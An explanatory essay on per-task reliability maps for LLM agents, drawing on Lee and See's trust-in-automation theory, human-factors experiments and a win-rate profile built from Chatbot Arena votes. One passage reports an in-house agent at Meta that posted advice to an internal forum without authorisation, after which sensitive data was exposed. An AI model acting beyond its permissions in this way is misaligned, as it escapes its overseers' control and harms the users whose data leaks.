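# Per-task reliability maps for LLM agents: what Lee and See's account of calibrated trust predicts, and whether win rates measure the right thing

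## Trust, reliance and the idea of a reliability map

A reliability map shows an AI agent's measured reliability separately for each type of task. An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that takes actions with tools, such as searching a company's files or running code. These agents do some kinds of work well and others badly. The map is meant to help users delegate freely where the agent is strong, and check its work or do the task themselves where it is weak.

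Users need the help because an agent's output reveals little about whether its work is correct. An agent that has misread a file writes up the result in the same fluent, orderly prose as one that read it correctly. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, observes that a model may excel in one domain and hallucinate (assert falsehoods fluently) in another, and that overall rankings miss this unevenness.

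A case from March 2026 shows how such a mistake gets through. After a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that in one incident an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, a report for Fortune, quotes the statement with "agent" where Amazon's page now has "AI tool". Amazon blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far, and denies that AI-written code played any part. Roytburg also relays an earlier, harsher account from the Financial Times, which reported four high-severity incidents in one week and an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor until someone deleted the reference.

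The dispute is about how much of the trouble to blame on AI. Amazon's own account, in which an agent gave a wrong answer and a professional acted on it, is enough here. "User error" is a fair name for that, though it leaves open what the user could have known. Amazon did not describe what the engineer could see about where the answer came from, so we don't know whether there was a warning to miss.

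### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Researchers had studied mistakes of this sort for decades before language models, in places such as cockpits, ships and factories. Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms that later work adopted in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or bad decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, and it can promote both misuse and disuse.

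Most of what follows draws on the theory of trust in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in Human Factors. They describe misuse as people inadvertently violating critical assumptions and relying on automation inappropriately. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the controllers' potential benefit.

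Overreliance on an LLM agent means accepting its work when the work is wrong, or not checking the work when a check was worth the effort. Under the second condition, someone who puts an agent's untested change into a payment system has overrelied on the agent even if the change happens to work.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning that the person uses the automation or accepts what it does. Many of the definitions they reviewed blur this distinction. An influential one from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and other writers treat trust as the state of being at risk. To separate these concepts, Lee and See use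 a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviours such as reliance as far as circumstances permit.

A reliability map is information, so it acts on beliefs, which are three steps away from the behaviour it is supposed to improve. Other factors intervene along the way. Lee and See mention workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand; an operator may trust the automation, intend to use it and never switch it on. People may also rely on automation they don't trust. A lawyer who thinks poorly of an agent's contract summaries may still send one out on a Friday evening because nobody has an hour to read the contract. Pressure from management can increase reliance without changing trust. Roytburg reports, again from the Financial Times, that Amazon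 had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools, though nobody outside the company can tell whether that influenced the engineer who followed the bad advice.

A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish whether a map has reduced overreliance, because users may report trusting the agent more selectively and still accept all of its output.

Reliance also comes in degrees. Lee and See treat it as switching automation on or off to keep the discussion tractable, as they acknowledge. A user of an LLM agent has many options between accepting the result and rejecting it. They can skim it, run the tests, check the figures but not the wording, or throw half of it away and start again.

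### How trust can fit capability, or fail to

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Lee and See graph it with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line marks where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, where trust exceeds capability and may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

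The same graph also shows resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Lee and See illustrate it by marking off a range of capability and showing the range of trust that corresponds to it. The two ranges are equal when resolution is good. When it is poor, a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, so the automation can get much better or worse while the user's trust barely changes.

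Trust and capability need a common scale before they can be plotted as numbers on such a graph. One definition in the review, from Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), ties trust to the subjective probability that a person assigns to future events. Under this definition, researchers can ask users how often they expect an agent to succeed and compare the answer with its success rate, the share of attempts in which it did the task correctly. This makes the mismatch between trust and capability measurable, although it leaves out some of trust, which is an attitude and involves more than a forecast.

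Lee and See's other two terms describe what a person's trust applies to. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person trusts particular functions of a system separately, rather than holding a single view of the whole system. An autopilot has named modes, and pilots can learn to trust each one differently. An LLM agent usually has one text box for requests as different as a poem, a tax calculation and a database migration, so the interface doesn't prompt the user to trust the agent differently on each.

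A user's trust can be functionally specific and still have poor resolution. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of one kind of task and 30% of another, and a user expects 66% on the first and 64% on the second. The user distinguishes the two functions, but expects their success rates to differ by 2 percentage points when they actually differ by 65.

A warning label does little for either property. At Meta, in the same month as the Amazon outages, an employee followed advice that an in-house agent had posted to an internal forum without authorisation. For nearly two hours afterwards, unauthorised staff could reach sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge, in comments repeated by Futurism, that the employee knew the author was a bot and that a disclaimer in the footer indicated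 this. But that kind of footer appears under everything the agent posts, good and bad. At best it lowers trust in all the posts, and the reader still has to guess which ones deserve suspicion.

Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability, whether over time or between situations. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust from moment to moment, while someone with low temporal specificity responds only to long-run shifts. An LLM agent's capability can change overnight if a vendor replaces the underlying model, and it also depends on the material the agent reads. The Amazon failure looks like a problem with that material. An agent that answers questions from an internal wiki may do very well on current pages and badly on pages that nobody has updated. A map with a single cell (one agent on one task type) for "questions about internal systems"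 would average over both kinds of page, and might well have shown the engineer a high number. Maps mainly serve functional specificity. They help with temporal specificity only if someone keeps the measurements up to date and the task types capture the change that matters.

Making people warier may not cure overreliance, because the problem may not simply be too much trust. Lee and See cite a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who scored people on their complacency toward automation in general and then had them monitor automation for failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people caught 53.4% of the failures and the less complacent caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say this merits further study. A single surprising result is weak evidence, but it fits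 the rest of the framework, in which the overall level of trust matters less than which automation people trust and in which situations.

### Right on average and wrong on every task

An invented example illustrates the fault. An office uses an agent for four types of task, in equal numbers. The agent succeeds on 95% of the first type, 80% of the second, 55% of the third and 30% of the fourth. The user expects it to succeed 65% of the time, whatever the task.

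| Task type (invented) | Agent's success rate | User's trust | Trust minus success | Failures in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting data files | 95% | 65% | −30 points | 5 |
| Drafting routine letters | 80% | 65% | −15 points | 20 |
| Summarising contracts | 55% | 65% | +10 points | 45 |
| Reconciling invoices | 30% | 65% | +35 points | 70 |

The four success rates average 65%, which matches the user's trust in the agent as a whole, so a survey that asked only "how often does the agent get things right?" would show perfect calibration. Yet the user is wrong about every task, by 22.5 points on average, trusting the agent too little on files and letters and too much on contracts and invoices. In Lee and See's terms, the user's trust has no functional specificity and no resolution, because it is the same for every task even though the success rates differ by up to 65 points.

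Lee and See note that before people have any experience of their own with a system, reputation and gossip shape their trust. Both tend to be about the system as a whole, as when a colleague says, "It's pretty good, but watch it." A published ranking of models by overall score has the same defect, because it doesn't separate one kind of task from another. Even direct experience can blur into a general impression if users don't keep track of which jobs went wrong.

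A user with the same 65% trust in the agent on every type of task has no reason to check one type before another. Suppose the agent does 400 tasks, 100 of each type, and fails on 140. The user has time to check 200 of the results, and a check always catches a failure. If the user picks results at random, they catch about 70 failures and let about 70 through. A user who knew the four success rates would use all 200 checks on the contracts and invoices, catch 115 failures and let 25 through. That reduces the number of missed failures by almost two thirds, with the same agent and the same number of checks.

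The average also depends on which tasks the agent is given. If the office starts giving it only contracts and invoices, its success rate drops to 42.5%. A user who still expects 65% now overtrusts the agent as a whole, even though the agent hasn't changed.

A reliability map is meant to correct this fault, but the arithmetic overstates the map's benefit in at least two ways. It assumes that the displayed numbers are right and that the user will act on them.

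### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See also divide the information that trust should rest on into three kinds. Performance information covers what the automation does now and has done in the past, and how reliable and predictable it has been. Process information covers how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose information covers why the designers built it, and so whether a given use is one they intended. The three kinds parallel ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities by which people judge one another, and Lee and See fit the bases of trust from 14 earlier studies into them.

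A reliability map gives only performance information, which is a practical place to start for an LLM agent. Even a language model's developers cannot fully explain how it arrives at an answer, but anyone with enough tasks and a way of marking them can measure how often the answers are right. Performance is also the kind of information that varies most obviously by task. Lee and See link it to achieving specific goals, and they take this link as evidence that trust depends on task and situation.

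Still, process information would have helped the Amazon engineer most, and no success rate supplies it. The engineer needed to know that the answer came from an out-of-date wiki page. Purpose information might also have helped, if nobody had built the tool to advise on changes to a live shopping site. An interface that shows a source and its date beside each answer gives users information that a map cannot, so a designer may want both.

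Trust based on performance alone may also be brittle. Lee and See report from studies of human relationships that trust with several bases can be more stable than trust with only one, and that trust based on another person's motives survives better than trust based only on a record of reliability. It is uncertain whether this applies to software, and Lee and See discuss the difficulty of extending ideas about trust in people to machines. If it does, a user who trusts an agent with contracts only because of a figure on a reliability map could go from misuse to disuse, abandoning the agent after one embarrassing failure.

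Lee and See also describe how people infer a system's inner workings from its performance, and its designers' intent from its workings. Even if the 95% beside "reformatting data files" is accurate, someone who sees it may conclude that the agent understands data, and then place unwarranted trust in its statistical analysis, which nobody has tested.

Gu's capability profile is the most developed proposal of this kind for LLM agents. It maps each model and task type to a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons on the voting site Chatbot Arena in which people preferred that model's answer. Gu would use the profile to choose which model gets a task and would show users the figures behind the choice. This leaves open whether showing people reliability by task improves their reliance, and whether win rates, which measure voters' preferences, belong in a map that people will use to decide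 what to leave unchecked.

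## What the trust framework predicts when users see reliability by task

Lee and See's account of trust long predates the use of language models for office work, but it is specific enough to yield predictions about a reliability map, not all of them favourable.

### The loop from information to reliance and back

Lee and See treat trust and reliance as a closed loop, in which trust affects how people use automation and the experience of using it changes their trust. A user deciding whether to let an agent reconcile a batch of invoices starts with information, perhaps from the screen, a colleague or last week's results, and forms a belief from it, such as that the agent handles invoices well. That belief shapes the user's trust in the agent, as do the user's general readiness to trust and the norms of the workplace. Trust then combines with other considerations, such as perceived risk and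 the effort of using the agent, to form an intention to delegate the work or keep it. If the user does delegate, they look at some of the agent's work, and the loop starts again with this new information.

Lee and See argue that a small difference between two people's initial trust can become large as the loop between trust and use repeats. People seldom use automation they distrust, so they see little evidence that could restore their trust. People who trust automation highly monitor it less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Lee and See use this to explain why operators sometimes end up running everything automatically or everything manually.

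How much people can learn about automation without using it depends on the kind of automation. A pilot can watch a system that highlights possible targets without relying on it, but an operator has to let a controller run a pump to find out how well it does. Most work by LLM agents is like the pump controller's, in that someone who never gives an agent invoices won't see how well it handles them.

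A map enters at the start of the loop, as information, and can give users evidence that their own experience would not. It can show someone who gave up on the agent after two bad contracts that the agent succeeds on 95% of data files. It can also show a satisfied user that the agent fails on many of the invoices they have stopped checking. Lee and See sort information about automation by level of detail, from the whole system down to its functions, sub-functions and modes. They suggest that trust may become specific to a function only if people have information at that level, which a map supplies.

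### Lee and See's advice to designers, and their warning

Some of Lee and See's design advice, which they call tentative, comes close to specifying a reliability map. They advise designers to show the automation's past performance and how it depends on the situation, and to help operators recognise which situation they are in. They also advise aiming for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. By that standard, whether a map leads people to use an agent more or less doesn't by itself show whether the map has succeeded.

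But Lee and See warn that "availability of information alone will not ensure appropriate trust", because people take in information through three processes, and a table of percentages suits only one of them.

A map's designer probably has the analytic process in mind, in which the user estimates the chance of success, weighs the downsides and decides. Lee and See think accounts of trust based on this process overstate how much people calculate, since even expert decision makers seldom compare all their options.

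In the analogical process, people put a thing in a category and give it the trust that the category has earned. Trust based on rules, reputation or gossip works this way. Lee and See cite an experiment on alarms by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995). False alarms usually make people slower to respond, but a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. An office rumour might similarly counteract a reliability map's effect on trust. Reading a map also requires an analogical judgement, because the user has to decide which task type the current job belongs to.

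The affective process is people's emotional response when automation meets or violates their expectations. In Lee and See's model, these feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences them. Vivid cases and frequency counts also lead people to judge risks differently than bare percentages do. A user who once sent a client a wrong total may find that memory more persuasive than the 95% on the screen.

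Appearance also affects trust. Lee and See report that people judge websites partly by features such as photographs and a street address, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. So a polished map with a decimal place in every cell could raise trust in the agent regardless of the numbers. But they also cite a signal-detection experiment in which people gave more weight to sources that the display marked as reliable, so people can use reliability cues.

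### Whether one bad task spoils the others

A reliability map can improve delegation only if people can trust an agent with one task while distrusting it with another. Early experiments suggested that people can do this with industrial controllers.

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose two pumps and heater could each run automatically or under manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and See report that trust fell only in the faulty controller, not in similar but functionally independent ones.

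Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, ran two more experiments on a simulated process and again found that distrust of one component did not spread to independent components. But it did spread between functions of the same component. This complicates the case for maps, because it is not obvious whether an LLM agent's task types are more like separate components or functions of one component. They differ as much as a pump and a heater do, but a single model does all of them, under one name and through one text box. If users think of the agent as one component with many functions, these experiments predict that showing low reliability on one task type will lower trust in the agent on the task types it does well.

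Later researchers found that distrust could spread even between separate aids. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants behaved as though they had combined their experience of both aids into one reliability figure for the whole system. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid separately.

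With only two gauges, one poor aid makes up half the system, so blending them is understandable. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect, yet the poor aid reduced people's use of the perfect ones. The effect was larger when the poor aid raised false alarms than when it missed real failures. Another 2013 article, by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, appears to describe the same experiment, so the two should probably not count as separate confirmations.

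Distrust can spread even when people haven't used the devices. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people to imagine a flight. People who read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake reported less trust in other equipment on board, including the autopilot and the landing gear, than people who read about an uneventful flight. A second survey, of 120 people, found the same effect after a faulty fuel warning in a rental car. In both surveys, the people who said they felt most negative about failing automation lost the most trust in devices that had not failed, which fits Lee and See's emphasis on feeling.

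These surveys are weaker evidence against maps than they appear, because the respondents knew nothing about the autopilot's reliability. An airline that maintains its oxygen masks badly may well maintain other equipment badly too. It is reasonable for some distrust to spread between functions that share a cause of failure, as an LLM agent's tasks often do. For example, an agent that misreads tables in contracts may also misread them in invoices. Spreading distrust is clearly a mistake only when people have good evidence that the other functions work, and a map would provide that evidence.

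Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave participants something like a reliability map, with feedback on the performance of every component. According to the summary in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022), people no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. If a per-task map works the same way, users' trust will vary across its cells by less than the numbers warrant.

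### Four voices in a smart home

Lopez and colleagues tried to separate the components more thoroughly. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or by asking a voice assistant. Some students had one assistant for the whole house, while others had four, each with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, it worked 60% of the time in the living room and still worked perfectly in the other three rooms. After each block, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

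| Trust reported in Lopez and colleagues | Living room (became faulty) | Other three rooms, average |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, before the faults | 47 | 46 |
| One voice, after | 21 | 65 |
| Four voices, before the faults | 45 | 45 |
| Four voices, after | 24 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell in the living room, and the small drop in the other rooms was not statistically significant. With one voice, trust fell in the living room and rose in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as system-wide trust because the fault changed people's view of rooms where nothing had changed. They conclude that separate voices produce component-specific trust.

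That conclusion depends on what one wants trust to do. After the faults, the one-voice group trusted the good rooms 44 points more than the bad one, while the four-voice group trusted them only 18 points more. The true difference in reliability was 40 points. A trust rating is not a probability, so the closeness of 44 to 40 may mean little, but the one-voice group's trust had better resolution. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that this group may have been correcting trust that was too low to begin with. If so, seeing a weak function beside strong ones helped people appreciate the strong ones. A map also puts weak and strong cells side by side, so it might have the same effect.

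The students' behaviour varied less than their ratings. They used the living-room automation less after it became faulty, but the number of voices made no significant difference to which rooms they automated. Giving an agent a separate persona for each task type might therefore change what users say about it more than how they use it. Lee and See also advise caution with human-like features, which can give people false expectations.

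Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why the pasteurisation operators trusted each controller separately while the gauge monitors did not. First, most studies that found system-wide trust gave people a hard task, a second task or a time limit, which may have left them little attention to track each aid. Second, most participants had used the equipment for less than an hour. Only three studies ran over several days, and they are among the few that found component-specific trust. Both explanations are plausible, though nobody had varied exposure to test the second. They suggest that spillover between cells will be worst among new and busy users.

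### Telling people where a tool is weak

Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested something close to a two-cell reliability map, using instruction instead of a display. Air traffic controllers in a real-time simulation used an automated tool to help them find aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic and less reliable in "Free Flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. Before the experiment, Masalonis told one group that the tool would do worse in those scenarios.

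The trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight, as he had predicted, so the information did make trust more specific. But their overall performance was no better. They reported more conflicts, both real and false, which means that they had lowered their threshold for reporting a conflict without getting better at telling real ones from false ones. Surprisingly, given that the training was a warning, they also said they were more likely than the untrained group to accept the tool's judgements without question. This was usually the right choice because the tool was usually right.

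Masalonis also found that trust was related to unquestioning acceptance only among the untrained controllers. In Lee and See's model, information changes reliance by changing trust. The trained controllers may instead have followed what they had learned about the tool, regardless of how much they trusted it. A map that works this way could change reliance without changing trust ratings.

A later experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that knowing when a tool was reliable improved performance, but only when people were busy. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, gave 16 novices four minutes at a time to reroute five aircraft around bad weather. In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three for each aircraft. In reliable scenarios with a single recommendation, the tool picked the best route for four of the five aircraft;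 in unreliable ones, it never did. Half the participants were trained beforehand to know when its recommendations would be good. When side tasks were few, the trained and untrained groups did about equally well, because people had time to examine other routes. When side tasks were frequent, the trained group did better. With eight people in each group this result is tentative, but it makes sense, because a reliability map is most useful to people who don't have time to check everything and must choose what to check.

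Woroch and colleagues described the tool's reliability in words rather than percentages because Wiegmann (2002) had found in a laboratory study that some people agreed with an automated aid about as often as it was right. If an aid is right 80% of the time, these people accept about 80% of its recommendations. If there are two possible answers and they choose at random which recommendations to reject, they will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials. They would be right on 80% if they accepted every recommendation.

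A user of a reliability map could make a similar mistake by checking a random 20% of the results in a cell marked 80% reliable. If 20 out of 100 results are wrong, the user will find about four of them. The 80% figure implies a 20% failure rate but doesn't show which results failed, so it can't by itself justify checking exactly a fifth of them.

### Complacency when attention is scarce

A high reliability score for a task may encourage users to stop checking the agent's work on it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied a similar lapse in monitoring in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants,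 at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every 10 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. Lee and See report that follow-up studies found the same pattern with rarer faults and with experienced pilots, so inexperience was not the explanation.

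Office workers delegate to an agent so they can do something else, and monitoring failed under much the same condition. A map with fixed numbers may also make the agent look more consistent from one task to the next than it is. Lee and See report that people in the simulator became much better at catching failures after they took back the monitoring for 10 minutes. An office could do something similar by having staff occasionally do a task themselves that the map rates as one of the agent's strengths.

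Monitoring less can be reasonable, though. Lee and See cite Moray's alternative view that people who check reliable equipment less often may be balancing the time and effort of checking against the chance of failure, and may be doing it well. A map is supposed to encourage that. It becomes a problem if users also check less carefully, or if they keep ignoring a cell after it has become unreliable.

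### The user's confidence in their own work

A map shows how well the agent does, but the choice to delegate also depends on how well people think they would do the work themselves. Operators in Lee and Moray's research tended to use manual control when they were confident in their own skill and distrusted the automation, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, built a statistical model from operators' trust, self-confidence and individual biases that accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in their use of the plant's three automatic controllers. That is a good fit for a model of human behaviour, but because the model includes individual biases, the fit can't be attributed to trust alone.

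The same number can therefore lead two people to opposite decisions. Suppose an agent succeeds on 55% of contract summaries. A lawyer who expects to get 95% right will keep the work, while a new assistant who expects to get less than 40% right will hand it over. Both choices are sensible if both people are right about their own ability, but people sometimes misjudge it. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. An accurate map will not correct that error, because it shows only the agent's reliability, not the user's.

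The connection between trust and delegation may also depend on whether the agent seems like a machine or a colleague. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) reports two simulated process-control experiments in which people could hand work to automation or to what they believed was a human partner. Trust predicted delegation in both cases, but less strongly for the supposed human. Lee and See relay a possible explanation, which is that operators may feel wholly responsible for a machine's work but share responsibility with a person. Users might treat an agent that writes like a co-worker somewhat like a person. If so, a map that lowered their trust would change delegation less than it would for an ordinary machine.

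### Trust takes time to change

Lee and Moray found that trust lagged behind events. A fault had its largest effect at once, and the rest of the effect was spread over later trials. Lee and See say that a first-order differential equation can describe this. In its simplest form, the equation is

dT/dt = (C − T) / τ

where T is trust, C is the level that trust is moving towards, and τ is a time constant, which is small when trust adjusts quickly. If C changes suddenly and then stays put, trust closes about 63% of the gap in one time constant and 95% in three. Suppose an update to the agent cuts its success on some task from 90% to 50%, and a user's time constant is ten tasks. (These numbers are invented.) After ten tasks the user's trust is still at about 65%, and it takes roughly 30 to get down to 52%.

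In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation from an automated adviser lowered people's trust more than a right one raised it. The 75 participants each did 40 picture-recognition trials with an adviser that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust after each trial. Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose more after a right one when the answer they had first given alone was wrong. People were responding to how each trial turned out for them, which a long-run percentage doesn't show.

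Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even faults that had no effect on the overall performance of the plant in their study. An agent that misspells a client's name in an otherwise correct report may therefore lose more trust than its success rate would justify.

One finding favours maps. Lee and See report that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one, and that people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. A map gives that kind of warning. A user who knows that the agent is bad at invoices may accept a bad invoice and keep using the agent for data files. The danger is that the same user may also keep using it for invoices, having got used to the errors.

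### Four predictions and what would refute them

Each comparison is between users with a map and similar users without one, where both groups use the same agent for the same tasks.

1. Users with a map will rely less on the agent in its weak cells. They will check more of its work there, or keep those tasks for themselves. The prediction fails if people who have read a low number, and who have the time and skill to act on it, accept as much unchecked work as everyone else. It also fails if reliance falls by the same amount in every cell, because that would be general wariness, which a footer disclaimer might produce just as well.

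2. Users with a map will rely more on the agent in its strong cells and monitor it less. Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks in a 95% cell and gets 50 wrong. A user who checks half of them at random lets about 25 errors through, and one who checks a tenth lets about 45 through. More errors in strong cells are therefore part of the prediction. The user has saved 400 checks, though, and if these go to a cell where 70% of the work is wrong, they will catch about 280 errors. If users check the strong cells as often as before, the prediction is wrong. Complacency would add a further loss, because users would miss more of the errors in the work they did check. If they check less often but just as carefully, then they have only moved their attention, and the complacency research does not apply to them.

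3. A map will have little effect on reliance where users can neither judge the work nor correct it. Someone who cannot read Portuguese learns from a map that the agent often mistranslates it, but still cannot find the mistakes. With a deadline and no translator, this person will probably use the translation anyway. Trust should fall in such a case while reliance stays put. A large fall in reliance among these users would refute the prediction, provided that the researchers had not also given them a new way out, such as a colleague to pass the work to.

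4. When the agent changes and someone updates the map, reliance will take a number of tasks to catch up. If users change their behaviour fully on the first task after the update, then trust inertia does not govern how people use a map. This is the least secure of the four predictions, because the evidence for inertia comes mostly from people who discovered faults through experience. The controllers in Masalonis's study changed their trust after a brief explanation, and a number on a screen might work as quickly.

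The framework gives no firm prediction about whether trust spills over between cells. The pasteurisation experiments suggest little spillover if users see the task types as independent, and some if they see them as functions of one agent. The gauge studies suggest that a weak cell will lower trust in the others, while the one-voice group in the smart home suggests that it may raise it. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same strong cell, for example 90%, next to a 30% cell for one group and an 85% cell for the other. Any difference in how the groups treat the 90% cell would be spillover.

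### Whether calibration is the right goal

All four predictions assume that a user's trust should match the agent's capability. Some trust researchers, including Lee, have since come to see this goal as too narrow. Automation has become more capable and organisations less hierarchical, so people increasingly work alongside automation rather than supervising it. Calibration covers how a machine's qualities affect a person's trust, but not how the person can influence the machine or how well the two cooperate and recover from trouble. On this view, designers should make automation responsive so that trust can develop through interaction, and an ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more than a high reliability score.

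The criticism applies better to LLM agents than to pumps, because a user can correct an agent halfway through a job, explain what the numbers are for, or ask where a claim came from. A responsive agent might stop at an invoice with two different totals and ask which one to use. The success rate for "reconciling invoices" doesn't measure whether the agent will ask, and the user can't change that rate by giving better instructions mid-task.

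A defender of calibration can reply that people often have to decide whether to delegate a task before they interact with the agent. Someone choosing which of 40 jobs to hand over needs to estimate how well the agent will do each one. Responsiveness can also mislead, because an agent that asks polite questions and readily accepts corrections may win trust without making fewer mistakes, much as a photograph can make a website seem more credible.

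The defender can also say that responsiveness is itself a capability, which users can trust too much or too little. Suppose one agent stops to ask about nine of every ten invoices it would otherwise get wrong, and another asks about only two. Both may seem equally cooperative in conversation, but users need to check the second agent's work far more, and a map could include this difference if someone measured it.

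## How a win-rate capability profile is built

The win rates in Gu's profile come from votes on Chatbot Arena, which anyone can use for free.

### One prompt, two anonymous models

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, and two unnamed models chosen by the site answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to the *FAQ* of Arena, the company that now runs the site, votes by people who already know which models they are comparing don't count towards the rankings.

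In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ask users to compare answers rather than grade them, because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes. To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answers blind and look up the facts. The students agreed with the crowd on 73% to 83% of comparisons, and with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

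They also found that one model's lead over another can depend heavily on the topic. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a newer version of GPT-4 compare the original GPT-4's answers with those of Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model. The original GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python, 66.7% on poetry and 53.3% on film recommendations. With so few prompts, the gap between poetry and films could be due to chance, but the gap between games and films is too large to be.

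### From prompts to task types

Gu's capability profile extends this idea to many models and 30 task types drawn from the prompts. Sentence-BERT turns each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Gu then shortens the lists with a method such as UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring prompts close together.

Next, an algorithm called K-means sorts the prompts into 30 clusters. It looks for the grouping that makes this sum as small as possible:

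Σⱼ Σ_{x in Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here x is a prompt's shortened list, Cⱼ is a cluster and μⱼ is the cluster's centre. Each prompt should lie close to the centre of its own cluster. Gu merges very small clusters into the nearest large one, and can label each cluster with its most frequent words. Prompts are grouped together because their text is similar, which doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard for models.

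For each model m and task type c, the win rate is

w(m, c) = comparisons of type c that m won / all comparisons of type c that involved m

Win rates are easy to misread because ties count in the denominator. Suppose a model takes part in 100 comparisons about contracts, winning 45, losing 30 and tying 25. Its win rate is 45%, which looks like a losing record, although it won 60% of the comparisons that had a winner. Ties also limit the average win rate across models. Each comparison involves two models and has at most one winner, so if a quarter of the comparisons on a task type are ties, the win rates on that type average at most 37.5% (weighted by number of comparisons), however good the models are.

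The other number Gu computes is the tie rate, the share of all comparisons of type c that ended in a tie. It describes the task type, so it is the same for every model. Gu calls it a "coordination-risk cue" and takes frequent ties as a sign that requests of that type are ambiguous or that models disagree about them, but not as a measure of difficulty.

It isn't clear how Gu's data record "both are bad" votes. They may be counted under the outcome labelled "invalid", in which case the tie rate leaves out the cases where voters rejected both answers. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that such votes made up 17.1% of 1.26 million Arena votes on models that never changed.

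### What happens when a user delegates a task

If a user asks the system to check three invoices against their purchase orders, the system assigns the request to a task type, perhaps "accounts and invoices". It shows the user this guess, with its reasons or its confidence, and the user can correct it. An uncorrected wrong task type would bring up the wrong figures.

The system then picks the model with the highest win rate on that type, say 44%. If the tie rate is above a set threshold, the system adds safeguards. It can bring in the model with the second-highest win rate as an auditor, ask the user one clarifying question, or require sources or a step-by-step plan. Below the threshold, the chosen model works alone.

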